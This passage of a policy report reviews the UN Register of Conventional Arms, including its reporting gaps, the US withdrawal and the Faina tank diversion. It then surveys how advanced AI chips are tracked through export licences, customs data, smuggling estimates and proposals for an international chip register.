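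The recovery also did little to improve reporting from the regions where the Register matters most. Of the 70 states that reported on 2022, 37 were in Europe, 15 in the Americas, nine in Asia and Oceania, seven in Africa and two in the Middle East. Among the ten largest arms importers of 2018–22, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan did not report. Pakistan had reported 22 times before it stopped. Russia, then the second largest exporter, also did not report on 2022, only the second year it had missed.

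### The end of the annual report

Between 1993 and 2025 the Secretary-General published the returns every year in one document. The last, dated 22 July 2025, has 157 pages (United Nations 2025). In February 2026 UNODA told governments that it would instead publish their returns in its online database. It linked the decision to UN80, the cost-cutting and reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres started in 2025, and to a review of how the UN carries out tasks such as writing reports. The wording strongly suggests that the annual document has ended, though UNODA did not say so outright.

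UNODA's list of publications includes at least one supplement of late returns to every annual report from 1993 to 2016, and six each in 1999 and 2000. It includes none after 2016. After that, a government that missed the summer deadline appeared only in the database, if at all.

A database is easier to search than a 157-page document, and UNODA no longer has to compile and translate one. But the annual report was a fixed record that anyone could cite and check later, whereas returns disappeared from public view when UNODA replaced its database in 2019. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar also noted that the new database showed standardised entries, not the submissions themselves. The database is also incomplete. By Nijs's count, ten of the 76 returns for 2024 and 15 of the 79 for 2022 were on UNODA's website but not in the database. If UNODA doesn't add returns that arrive by email or through the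 treaty's tick-box, readers will have nowhere else to find them.

### The US withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, including the UN Register of Conventional Arms. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review he had ordered in February 2025. He declared that remaining in the listed bodies was contrary to US interests but gave no reason specific to the UN Register.

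The Register has no members and charges no fees, so there is little to withdraw from. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". In practice this means the United States stops filing returns and presumably stops sending experts to the review groups. UNODA is not on the memorandum's list. A later president could resume participation by filing a return, without a treaty or a vote.

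The US withdrawal could cause a large loss of data. SIPRI estimated in March 2025 that the United States supplied 43 per cent of the world's exports of major arms in 2020–24. If exporters' returns have covered about 90 per cent of the trade, as UNODA estimates, that coverage would fall to about 47 per cent without the United States, and to around 40 per cent if Russia also stays out.

Customers' returns can fill part of the gap. Japan and Poland, for example, report regularly, so their purchases of American weapons should still appear in the Register. Several of the biggest buyers in the Gulf do not report, so their purchases would be missing. Some transfers were missing even before the withdrawal. The US return for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft for seven countries, but Wezeman and Wezeman found public reports of at least 17 more, 12 of them for Qatar. Qatar sent no return, so neither country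 declared those 12 aircraft to the UN.

Reports to the OSCE could replace the American returns. The OSCE is not among the 66 bodies, and its members report their arms transfers each year on the Register's model. It has published those reports since 2017, so anyone could copy the American figures from there if the United States keeps sending them. That is not certain, because when the United States failed to report to the Register on time in 2021 and 2022, it also failed to report to the OSCE. The Arms Trade Treaty is not a substitute, because the United States signed it but never ratified it.

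A US withdrawal would damage a chip register even more, since American companies design most advanced AI chips and the US government already has licensing data on many of their exports. The register would lose its best supply-side source, and importers' returns could replace it only if the buyers were willing to report.

The first reporting deadline after the memorandum was 31 May 2026. By 23 August, 72 states had reported on 2025, according to Nijs, compared with 40 at the same point in 2022 and a total of 76 so far for 2024. Other governments did not follow the United States out in large numbers, at least in the first year, and late returns may still bring the 2025 total up to that of 2024. Nijs gives only totals, so it is unclear whether the United States filed a return despite the order, or whether Russia and China did.

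## Whether the Register built confidence or restrained arms purchases

Supporters of the Register claim that its returns give governments information they lacked, which makes governments less suspicious of one another and restrains their arms purchases. There is fairly good evidence that the returns provide new information, much less that they reduce suspicion, and hardly any that they restrain purchases.

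### What the returns added to public knowledge

SIPRI's arms transfers database lists the deliveries of major weapons since 1950 that its researchers have been able to trace through open sources, such as government documents, company announcements, the trade press and, since 1993, the Register itself. Unlike the Register, the database does not depend on governments' willingness to report. Wezeman and colleagues found that, as of November 2023, South East Asia's eleven governments had filed only six of a possible 44 returns for 2019–22. SIPRI could still estimate what each of them had imported. By its count, Myanmar, which has never reported to the Register, received 26 combat aircraft in 2019–23, more than any other country in the region.

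Wezeman and colleagues conclude that the numbers and types of major arms traded rarely stay secret for long. States' first reports to the Register revealed artillery deliveries that SIPRI had missed, but a government with a capable intelligence service probably learns little new from it.

The Register adds official confirmation. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, called this its main innovation, because the public had previously relied on private research institutes for such data. A foreign ministry can dismiss SIPRI's figure as a guess more easily than it can dismiss its own return, so official figures are a firmer basis for talks between governments. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found in mid-2020 that China and India, which then belonged to neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the OSCE, gave the Register data on their transfers that they published nowhere else. China has since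 joined the treaty.

Before the American withdrawal, UNODA estimated that the Register captured about 90 per cent of the arms trade, which is plausible as a rough figure. According to Holtom and colleagues, the top 20 exporters accounted for 98 per cent of the trade in 2012–21, and half of the top 20 since 1992 had reported for at least 27 of the 30 years. UNODA bases its figure on consistent reporting by the largest exporters, but an exporter can report regularly and still omit transfers. Russia has never reported an export to Algeria or Egypt, two of its biggest customers, although other official Russian sources confirm such exports. The true share is probably somewhat lower than 90 per cent.

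A weapon also counts towards the 90 per cent if only the exporter declares it. SIPRI's *Arms Flows to Sub-Saharan Africa* (2011) found that exporters had declared 296 tanks delivered to the region in 2005–2009 and that no recipient had declared any of them. In 30 cases both the exporter and the importer had sent a return. The importer reported no imports in 16 of these and figures that did not match in another seven, so the two sides agreed in at most seven.

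Some entries give little information because China and Russia do not name the types of weapon they export. Russia's twelve unnamed combat aircraft for Viet Nam were probably Yak-130s, light jets for training and ground attack, but someone reading only the return could have mistaken them for heavy fighters. Sweden has described the missiles it exported and named the buyer, but kept the number secret. Malaysia's more helpful return for 2021 identified six American attack helicopters of a type with limited capabilities, but described 48 Norwegian missiles only as "surface-to-surface". Wezeman and colleagues used other public sources to work out that these were probably Naval Strike Missiles, which can hit ships and land targets at long range.

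### The tanks that Ukraine reported and Kenya did not

On 25 September 2008 Somali pirates hijacked the *Faina*, a cargo ship carrying 33 T-72 tanks, rocket launchers and ammunition from Ukraine to Mombasa in Kenya. The shipping papers listed the Kenyan defence ministry as the recipient. A US Navy spokesperson alleged that the weapons were going to Southern Sudan, a self-governing region that had fought a long war against the Sudanese government and would become independent in 2011. Kenya and Ukraine denied it.

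These were not the first tanks. Ukraine's return for 2007 listed 77 T-72s, 40,000 automatic rifles and submachine guns, and 405 grenade launchers, all for Kenya. Kenya's own return, sent the day after the hijacking, declared no imports. Sunday Nation's *Report reveals arms imports* compared the two returns for Kenyan readers and added a further import from SIPRI's records, 15 jet fighters from Jordan. A government spokesman refused to discuss weapons purchases but promised that any would appear in the following year's return. SIPRI found in 2011 that no recipient in the region had declared a tank for 2005–2009, which suggests that Kenya did not keep this promise.

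A mismatch like this can have an innocent explanation. In VOA's *Kenyan Lawmakers Urge Probe of Weapons Seized by Pirates* (2008), Paul Holtom, then at SIPRI, pointed out that tanks shipped in the autumn may arrive in the next calendar year. But he added that some of the weapons seemed to have reached Kenya in the autumn of 2007. Accounts differ on whether Ukraine filed its return shortly before or shortly after the hijacking.

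Neither return mentioned Southern Sudan. Ukraine had entered Kenya as the final importer, so its return was accurate about the weapons and wrong about where they were going. Other evidence supplied the destination:

- Lewis, in *Skirting the Law*, a study for the Small Arms Survey in Geneva, obtained documents showing that the contracts were for "MOD/GOSS". The types of weapon in the contracts matched Ukraine's declared exports to Kenya.
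- Investigators read GOSS as "Government of Southern Sudan". UNIAN's *Ukraine denies pirate ship arms bound for Sudan* reports the Ukrainian arms exporter's explanation that it meant a department of the Kenyan defence ministry, "General Ordnance Supply and Security".
- Kenya claimed that the T-72s would replace its British-built tanks. Lewis found that in May 2007, three months after the contract for the T-72s, it had imported 2,000 shells that fitted the British tanks and not the T-72.
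- Witnesses saw tanks resembling T-72s at military sites near Juba, the southern capital, and satellite images showed vehicles of the right size there.

The US government had suspected the diversion before the hijacking. A leaked cable published in Capital FM's *How US raised storm over Sudan tankers* shows that American officials asked Ukraine about a planned shipment in July 2008 and were assured that the arms were for Kenya. At a later meeting, according to the Kyiv Post, an American official showed the Ukrainians a copy of a contract and satellite pictures of the tanks. Washington probably learned little from the Register. The return was more useful to people without satellite pictures, such as Kenyan journalists and independent researchers, because it gave them an official figure for deliveries they could not have counted themselves.

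Exposure did not stop the deliveries. Small Arms Survey's *Reaching for the gun* (2012) reports that the last of the *Faina*'s tanks reached South Sudan by late November 2011, more than three years after the hijacking. No UN embargo covered the south, but the 2005 peace agreement required its leaders to get approval for arms purchases from a joint board with the north, and they never sought it. Kenya was co-sponsoring a UN resolution towards an arms trade treaty at the time of the hijacking, and Institute for Security Studies' *Pirated Ship and the Veiled International Arms Trade* (2008) judged that the affair had damaged the country's reputation as a champion of arms control. But Holtom's *Ukrainian Arms Supplies to Sub-Saharan Africa* (2011) reports that Ukrainian, Kenyan and Southern Sudanese officials were still denying in early 2011 that the tanks had gone south.

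A chip register could receive the same kind of entry, with the right quantity and the wrong final destination.

### Whether the returns reduced mistrust

To show that returns reduced mistrust, a researcher would need to know what governments feared before and after reading them. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the evidence consists of officials' opinions and a few reports of consultations.

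South East Asia is a good case to examine because its governments buy most of their major weapons abroad, so full returns would cover most of what they acquire, and several of them dispute parts of the South China Sea with China. In 2023 SIPRI ran a project there, with UN trust fund money, to study and encourage reporting. Wezeman and colleagues counted the returns that the region's eleven countries had sent for 1992–2022 and asked their governments for their views. Officials from Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore replied, on condition that SIPRI did not attribute specific views to any of them.

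The eleven countries had sent 137 returns. Singapore had reported for 29 of the 31 years, Viet Nam for 23 and Malaysia for 21. The region's average reporting rate fell from 61 per cent in 1992–2001 to 51 per cent in the next decade and 18 per cent in 2012–21.

The officials described practical obstacles to reporting. The UN's request usually arrives in February and the deadline is the end of May, which leaves little time to collect figures from several agencies. Staff move to other posts, and their successors may not know what the Register is for. The officials agreed that the Register requires more of countries that import their weapons than of those that build them, but said this had not influenced whether their countries reported. Their answer counts against the theory that unequal treatment keeps importers from reporting, at least in these three countries. Every country in the region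 that had declared an actual transfer had also described the weapons, and since 1995 they had done so for all their imports, though the officials did not know why.

These findings concern how governments fill in the form. Wezeman and colleagues argue that publishing the region's arms imports should help build trust, because the imports are large enough to worry neighbouring countries. This is reasonable, but the study records no official who had used another country's return or felt reassured by one. The three governments that replied may also be more favourable to the Register than the eight that did not. Officials who don't know what the Register is for are unlikely to study their neighbours' returns, although defence planners elsewhere in government may.

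Evidence from consultations is just as thin. SIPRI says that governments use returns in consultations but names no cases. Holtom and colleagues explain that such exchanges are usually confidential and only occasionally become public. Their one example is Ukraine's return on Kenya, which they say was used in confidential talks as well as in the public debate. That return helped expose a government, which is different from reassuring one.

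Wezeman, who called the Register a "partial success" in 2019, found participation particularly low in regions with international tension and conflict, where reassurance would matter most.

### Regional systems in Europe and the Americas

The General Assembly's 1991 resolution also called on states to cooperate regionally on openness about arms. Regional bodies in Europe and the Americas responded with systems that use the Register's categories. The table shows their record as of mid-2020, according to Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar.

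| System | What members should do | Record |
|---|---|---|
| OSCE information exchange, agreed in 1997 | Share their Register returns with one another by 30 June | 35 states for 2016, 37 for 2017, 34 for 2018 |
| Organization of American States (OAS) exchange, since 1996 | Send the OAS their Register returns by 15 May | Eight states for 2010, four for 2011, two for 2012, none since |
| Inter-American transparency convention, in force since 2002 | Report their arms acquisitions every year, as a legal duty | Eight states have ever sent an annual report; none on transfers since 2014 |

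Two African conventions on small arms have done no better. The West African convention has not yet led to a public reporting system. The Central African convention requires its parties to report to the Register, but none of the eight did so for 2016–18.

The European exchange has lasted although it is only a political commitment, while the legally binding American convention has almost stopped working. One likely reason is that OSCE members hold regular talks on military security in Vienna, where other delegations may notice a missing report.

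Even good participation did not prevent war. Russia and Ukraine both reported to the Register and to the OSCE for 2016, 2017 and 2018, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. Blaming either system would be unfair, because the war did not begin with a misjudgement about imports. Russia also builds most of its own weapons, so reports that cover only trade could not have shown how its forces were growing.

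### Whether the Register restrained purchases

In his foreword to the 2003 UN expert group's report, Secretary-General Kofi Annan claimed that the Register discourages "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms". Researchers have mostly counted the reports countries submit and compared exporters' figures with importers'. There appears to be no published study of whether reporting changed what countries later bought, and no known case of a government cancelling an order because the Register would make it public.

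Such a study would be hard to do well because there is no suitable comparison group. The UN asked all its members to report from the start, so no similar countries were left out. Countries that don't report are a poor comparison group because their suppliers' returns may make their imports public anyway. Governments in tense regions also tend to buy more weapons and report less, so a simple comparison would credit the Register with the lower purchases of countries in calmer regions. Comparing the years before and after 1992 doesn't help either, because the Soviet Union, one of the two largest exporters, collapsed just as the Register began.

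South East Asia's reporting to the Register was strongest between 1996 and 2004 and then declined, while its share of world arms imports reached 10 per cent in 2008–12, the highest of the five-year periods since 1978 that Wezeman and colleagues compared. They trace much of the buying to a growing sense of insecurity, in which China's claims in the South China Sea played a large part, so the two trends alone don't show that governments bought more because they reported less.

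The American withdrawal may offer a slightly better test, because US sales to countries that don't report will no longer appear in the Register. But the US government publishes notices of its largest proposed arms sales, so the buyers' neighbours will still hear about many of them. Governments could make a chip register easier to evaluate by recording beforehand what each believes about the others' stocks, or by starting it in some regions earlier than in others.

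### What defenders and critics can claim

Critics can argue that the Register addresses the wrong danger. UNODA's *Assessing the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2009) acknowledges that the UN created the Register when war between states had long seemed the main threat to peace, and that the Register concentrates on weapons for attacks across borders. Most wars since then have taken place within states, and fighters have done much of the killing with small arms. Where rivalry between states is still intense, as in the Middle East, most governments do not report. The data that other governments send is often available elsewhere, arrives months late and usually leaves out weapons made at home. No government has to discuss the data or act on it.

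Defenders can accept much of this and still think the Register is worth having, because it costs little and gave the OSCE and the Arms Trade Treaty a common set of categories. The scheme started amid some scepticism, but by 1999 Chalmers and Greene could describe it as an established confidence-building measure, with 143 states having taken part. Defenders can also argue that a successful confidence-building measure leaves little trace, since nobody records the alarm that a published figure prevented. That may be true, but a measure that had no effect would also leave little trace.

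The argument about official data is stronger. If SIPRI had been the only source to report the 77 tanks, the Kenyan government could have denied that they existed. Because Ukraine had declared them to the UN, the government's spokesman declined to discuss them and promised a fuller report to the Register.

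## 2022 to 2026: how AI chip movements are tracked without a register

No government declares its AI chip trade to an international body the way Ukraine declared its tanks to the Register. Anyone tracking the chips has to combine US export records, customs statistics, court cases, press investigations and company accounts. The US government holds the most detailed of these records and does not publish them.

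### Export licences since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. The limits depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power on which Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed under the limits. It could sell the A800 and H800 to China until the 2023 change, and it then sold the H20. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

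A company applying for a licence tells BIS who is buying, how many chips they want and what for. American rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because its factories use American technology, so a sale from Taiwan to China needs a licence too. But according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a lawyers' briefing, until November 2026 companies needed licences only for shipments to about 40 countries, and for customers anywhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China or another embargoed country. Nvidia could therefore supply a Singaporean company's data centre in Malaysia without applying for a licence.

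A licence also records only that a transfer was permitted, as Arms Trade Treaty reports on authorised exports do. US customs filings record actual shipments, but only those that leave the United States. An assembler that sends servers from Taiwan to Malaysia files nothing with US customs, so the US government had no routine record of these sales, although it had legal authority over them.

### Quotas, laboratory tests and a withdrawn draft

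In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have filled much of this gap. Republic World's *US Commerce Department Withdraws Planned Rule on AI Chip Exports* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes its three tiers: allies could buy unlimited chips, much of the world could buy limited numbers, and countries of concern could buy none. PRIA's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, an automated summary of the regulation, says the limits covered 2025 to 2027 and that BIS would count exports against them. BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country with a quota. These totals would have been close to what a chip register would contain, but only American officials would have seen them.

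The totals never existed because in May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell China somewhat better chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming denial. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the ceiling for these chips as a TPP of 21,000. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the easier terms applied only to exports from the United States, and that BIS would still presume denial for sales from other countries.

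These terms required a chip made in Taiwan to pass through an American laboratory on its way to China, which would create an import record, a test report, a licence and an export filing. No other route for AI chips was so well documented. But according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. These records therefore now cover very little of the trade.

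A much broader draft rule surfaced in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that it would require companies to get American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and for 200,000 or more, their country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies. A former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over it.

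The draft would have given BIS a record of nearly every advanced chip that American companies sold abroad. Its withdrawal suggests that even the government best placed to keep such a record was reluctant to accept the burden on its exporters.

### The monthly reports of November 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it thought chips sent there were especially likely to be diverted to China. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, but the exporter must report each transaction with them to BIS by the first business day of the following month.

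National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports must contain:

- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export control classification
- the product's name and stock number
- its TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

This is much more than the Register requests, and BIS receives it within about a month. The monthly reports show that governments can ask chip companies for such data at short notice, though no one yet knows how accurate the data will be. But the reports cover few transactions. For example, a European company that buys chips for a data centre in Europe needs neither a licence nor a report, unless it serves restricted customers.

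The same rule also covers rented computing, which a record of shipments cannot show. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a later change of customers counts as a new transfer, so the owner may need permission for chips it has already installed.

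American officials will learn about such a change only if the data centre knows who its customers are and reports them honestly. Some host governments are also starting to ask data centres for information. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

### The Chip Security Act and location checks

All these records either end at delivery or rely on what the buyer reports afterwards. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to fit chips with a way to check their location, or to monitor them in another way. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: data centre inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

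A location signal uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it digitally and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A chip that replies this quickly to a computer in Kuala Lumpur can't be in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. The check therefore lets an honest owner prove that a chip is nearby, and an owner who can't do so has to explain why.

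The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its later conduct supports his account. Around the start of December, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show American government auditors where the chips are.

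The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, so its chances were good. Under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement and would choose the method, so the law might lead to inspections instead of signals.

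*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal training, objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for. That is a real danger. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which reported that smugglers who learned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list would have found nothing wrong.

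### Why customs codes cannot isolate AI chips

Many countries publish customs statistics every month. Because both the exporting and the importing country record each shipment, these statistics could in principle track chips as the Register tracks weapons, but no customs code is specific to AI chips.

Nearly all countries classify goods by the Harmonized System, a shared list of six-digit codes. Each country may add further digits, but only the first six mean the same thing everywhere. An AI chip changes code as it moves along the supply chain:

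| Form of the chip | Usual code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged processor | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and household appliances |
| Circuit board or graphics card | 8473.30 | Most other computer parts, such as motherboards |
| Server or rack of servers | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers that run websites or payrolls |

Two rulings by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) show how broad the codes are. CBP's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) puts a graphics unit that plugs into a computer under 8473.30. A March ruling (CBP, 2026) puts Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of the company's most advanced AI chips at the time, under 8471.50. A customs form could list that rack as one unit, just as it would a small server.

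Taiwan's export statistics give a partial view of AI chip movements. Taipei Times (2025) reported that exports of information, communications and audiovisual products reached $19.27 billion in September 2025, up 86.9 per cent from a year earlier. Officials attributed the growth to graphics cards and servers, but the total also includes many other electronic goods and does not show how many AI chips the servers contained. Because the total is in dollars, higher Nvidia prices would raise it even if the number of chips stayed the same.

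Export data can also mislead about where chips end up. Taiwan's exports to Mexico reached a record $2.7 billion in January 2025, 4.8 times the level a year earlier. TrendForce's *Taiwan's Exports to Mexico Soar 480% in January* (2025) names graphics cards as the main item. Assemblers in Mexico build servers largely for American customers, so most of those cards probably ended up in the United States. The same chips would then appear in both countries' exports, and adding the two would count them twice.

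UN trade statistics do not list Taiwan separately. World Trade Atlas (2026) explains that its source database puts Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia", a group that accounted for 23.9 per cent of the world's integrated circuit exports in 2024, more than China or South Korea. Researchers instead use figures from Taiwan's trading partners, as GTAIC's *Taiwan Foreign Trade* does. This works better than it would in the Register, because far more countries publish trade statistics than report their weapons, but it cannot separate AI chips from other integrated circuits.

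### How many chips smugglers took to China

Smugglers hide AI chips from customs, and some have labelled them as tea or toys, so the number smuggled can only be estimated. The best-known estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Its median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

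Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist considered two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large orders directly from server makers and divert part of them. They split the routes into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sells in a year, took a plausible range for each factor from press reports, and had a computer repeatedly draw random values from those ranges.

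The input ranges are very wide. A later study that reuses them gives 38 to 150 sellers in China, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives about 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million, so the median depends heavily on what the researchers thought likely between these extremes. In 2023 the same researchers had put the median for 2024 at 12,500 chips if smugglers made a concerted effort, less than a tenth of their later figure.

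CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. The listings that gave stock figures averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implies roughly 100,000 chips across all the listings. CNAS treats this as evidence that a market exists, not as a count of chips, because some listings were probably fake and the largest deals would never appear online.

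Better data is scarce partly because few people collect it. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and an enforcement budget of $55 million in 2024. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in three reported cases made more than twice that budget in profit.

Court cases and press investigations have since provided more evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figures are in H100-equivalents because many of the chips were other models. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI.

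Epoch AI estimated chip diversion to China from both the export side and the Chinese side, much as a mirror comparison does. For the export side, it listed alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to reach a median of 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller and arrived at 700,000. The two results are close, but this is weaker confirmation than two governments reporting the same number, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap and both estimates use some of the same press reports.

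The similarity to CNAS's estimate is not independent support either, because Epoch AI took its main assumptions about Chinese sellers from CNAS. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from CNAS's figure.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the export-side total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though the indictment specifically traces only $510 million of them to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites.

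The Megaspeed comparison checks a company's chip imports against its holdings. Few states' returns to the Register allow the same check for arms. The comparison cannot show where the other 50,000 chips went, and Epoch AI acknowledges that none of them may have reached China.

Its largest assumption is that investigators and journalists have uncovered about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate it based partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With the same allegations and no other adjustments, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10 per cent about 2.8 million. More cases have since come to light. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports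 to China* (2026).

### Estimates of sales and holdings

Researchers can count chips more reliably when companies sell them legally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers five designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and estimates that they had sold or delivered computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s. It draws on earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press. If a designer reports $30 billion of chip sales at an average price of $30,000, it has sold about a million chips.

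The method works best for Nvidia, which sells its chips and reports the revenue. Google and Amazon use their own chips mainly in their own data centres, so outsiders have less information about them. The total covers all chips sold, including any that no longer work.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides this stock among the main companies and types of customer. It is the nearest public equivalent to a record of holdings. Chips are counted under the company that owns them, so those an AI developer rents from a cloud company are counted under the cloud company. Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI has added separate estimates for them, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A register that recorded only owners would need a similar supplement to show who could train an advanced model.

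*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) is the main source on where the chips are, which none of these datasets shows in detail. For the paper, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues assembled public information on 500 large AI computing systems. The United States had about 75 per cent of the systems' combined performance and China about 15 per cent, while Britain, Germany and Japan had only marginal shares. But Pilz and colleagues estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. China's true share may be higher, because Chinese companies have had good reason to be discreet since 2022. Pilz and colleagues also caution that a system's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers abroad can reach many of these systems through the cloud.

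The table compares these sources as of December 2026.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licences | Buyers, quantities and stated uses, for about 45 countries and for companies from embargoed countries anywhere | Most sales to other countries; whether the chips were shipped and stayed put | US government |
| Monthly reports to BIS | Each sale to American-owned buyers in five countries, with model and quantity | All other buyers; anything after delivery | US government |
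| Location checks, if the Chip Security Act passes | Whether an exported chip is still where it should be | Chips from Chinese makers; who is using the chip | US government and chip companies |
| Customs statistics | Value of trade between countries, often monthly | Number of AI chips; smuggled goods; the final user | Public |
| CNAS and Epoch AI on smuggling | Rough scale of the illegal trade to China | The exact number; most of the buyers; rented computing | Public |
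| Epoch AI on sales and owners | World stock by designer, and the largest owners | Smaller designers; exact locations | Public |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Location of 500 large systems, by country | 80 to 90 per cent of capacity; remote users | Public |

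## Proposals for an international chip register, 2023 to 2026

No existing record tracks a chip from the factory to its final owner, and since 2023 several researchers have proposed a register that would. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a directory of chip owners. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described how states could account for their chips as they do for nuclear material. A proposal on an online forum would have an international non-profit organisation run the register. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis studied a register run by the US government alone.

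The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a chip register in its draft treaty.

| Proposal | Who reports | What they record | Who sees it | Checks | Purpose |
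|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Factories, then each holder up to the final owner | Each chip's number and owner | A consortium of governments | Factory monitoring; random samples of chips | Verify rules on training AI models |
| Baker | States | Location, type and number of each chip; machines that make chips | An international organisation | Several layers of inspection, cameras, satellites | The same |
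| Forum proposal | Makers, buyers and sellers | Each chip's number, owner and renters | Anyone, by default | Random samples; refundable deposits | Identify who could train the riskiest models |
| Convergence Analysis | Chip makers and sellers | Chips made and transferred | US Commerce Department | Threat of losing American supplies | Enforce export controls |
| Scher and colleagues | States | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections of chips in all but the smallest clusters | The treaty's technical body | Inspections, sales records, satellites, intelligence | Halt work towards superintelligence |

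### Following chips from the factory

Shavit proposed a way for governments to check one another's promises about AI training, such as a promise not to train certain dangerous models without approval. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for traces of forbidden training.

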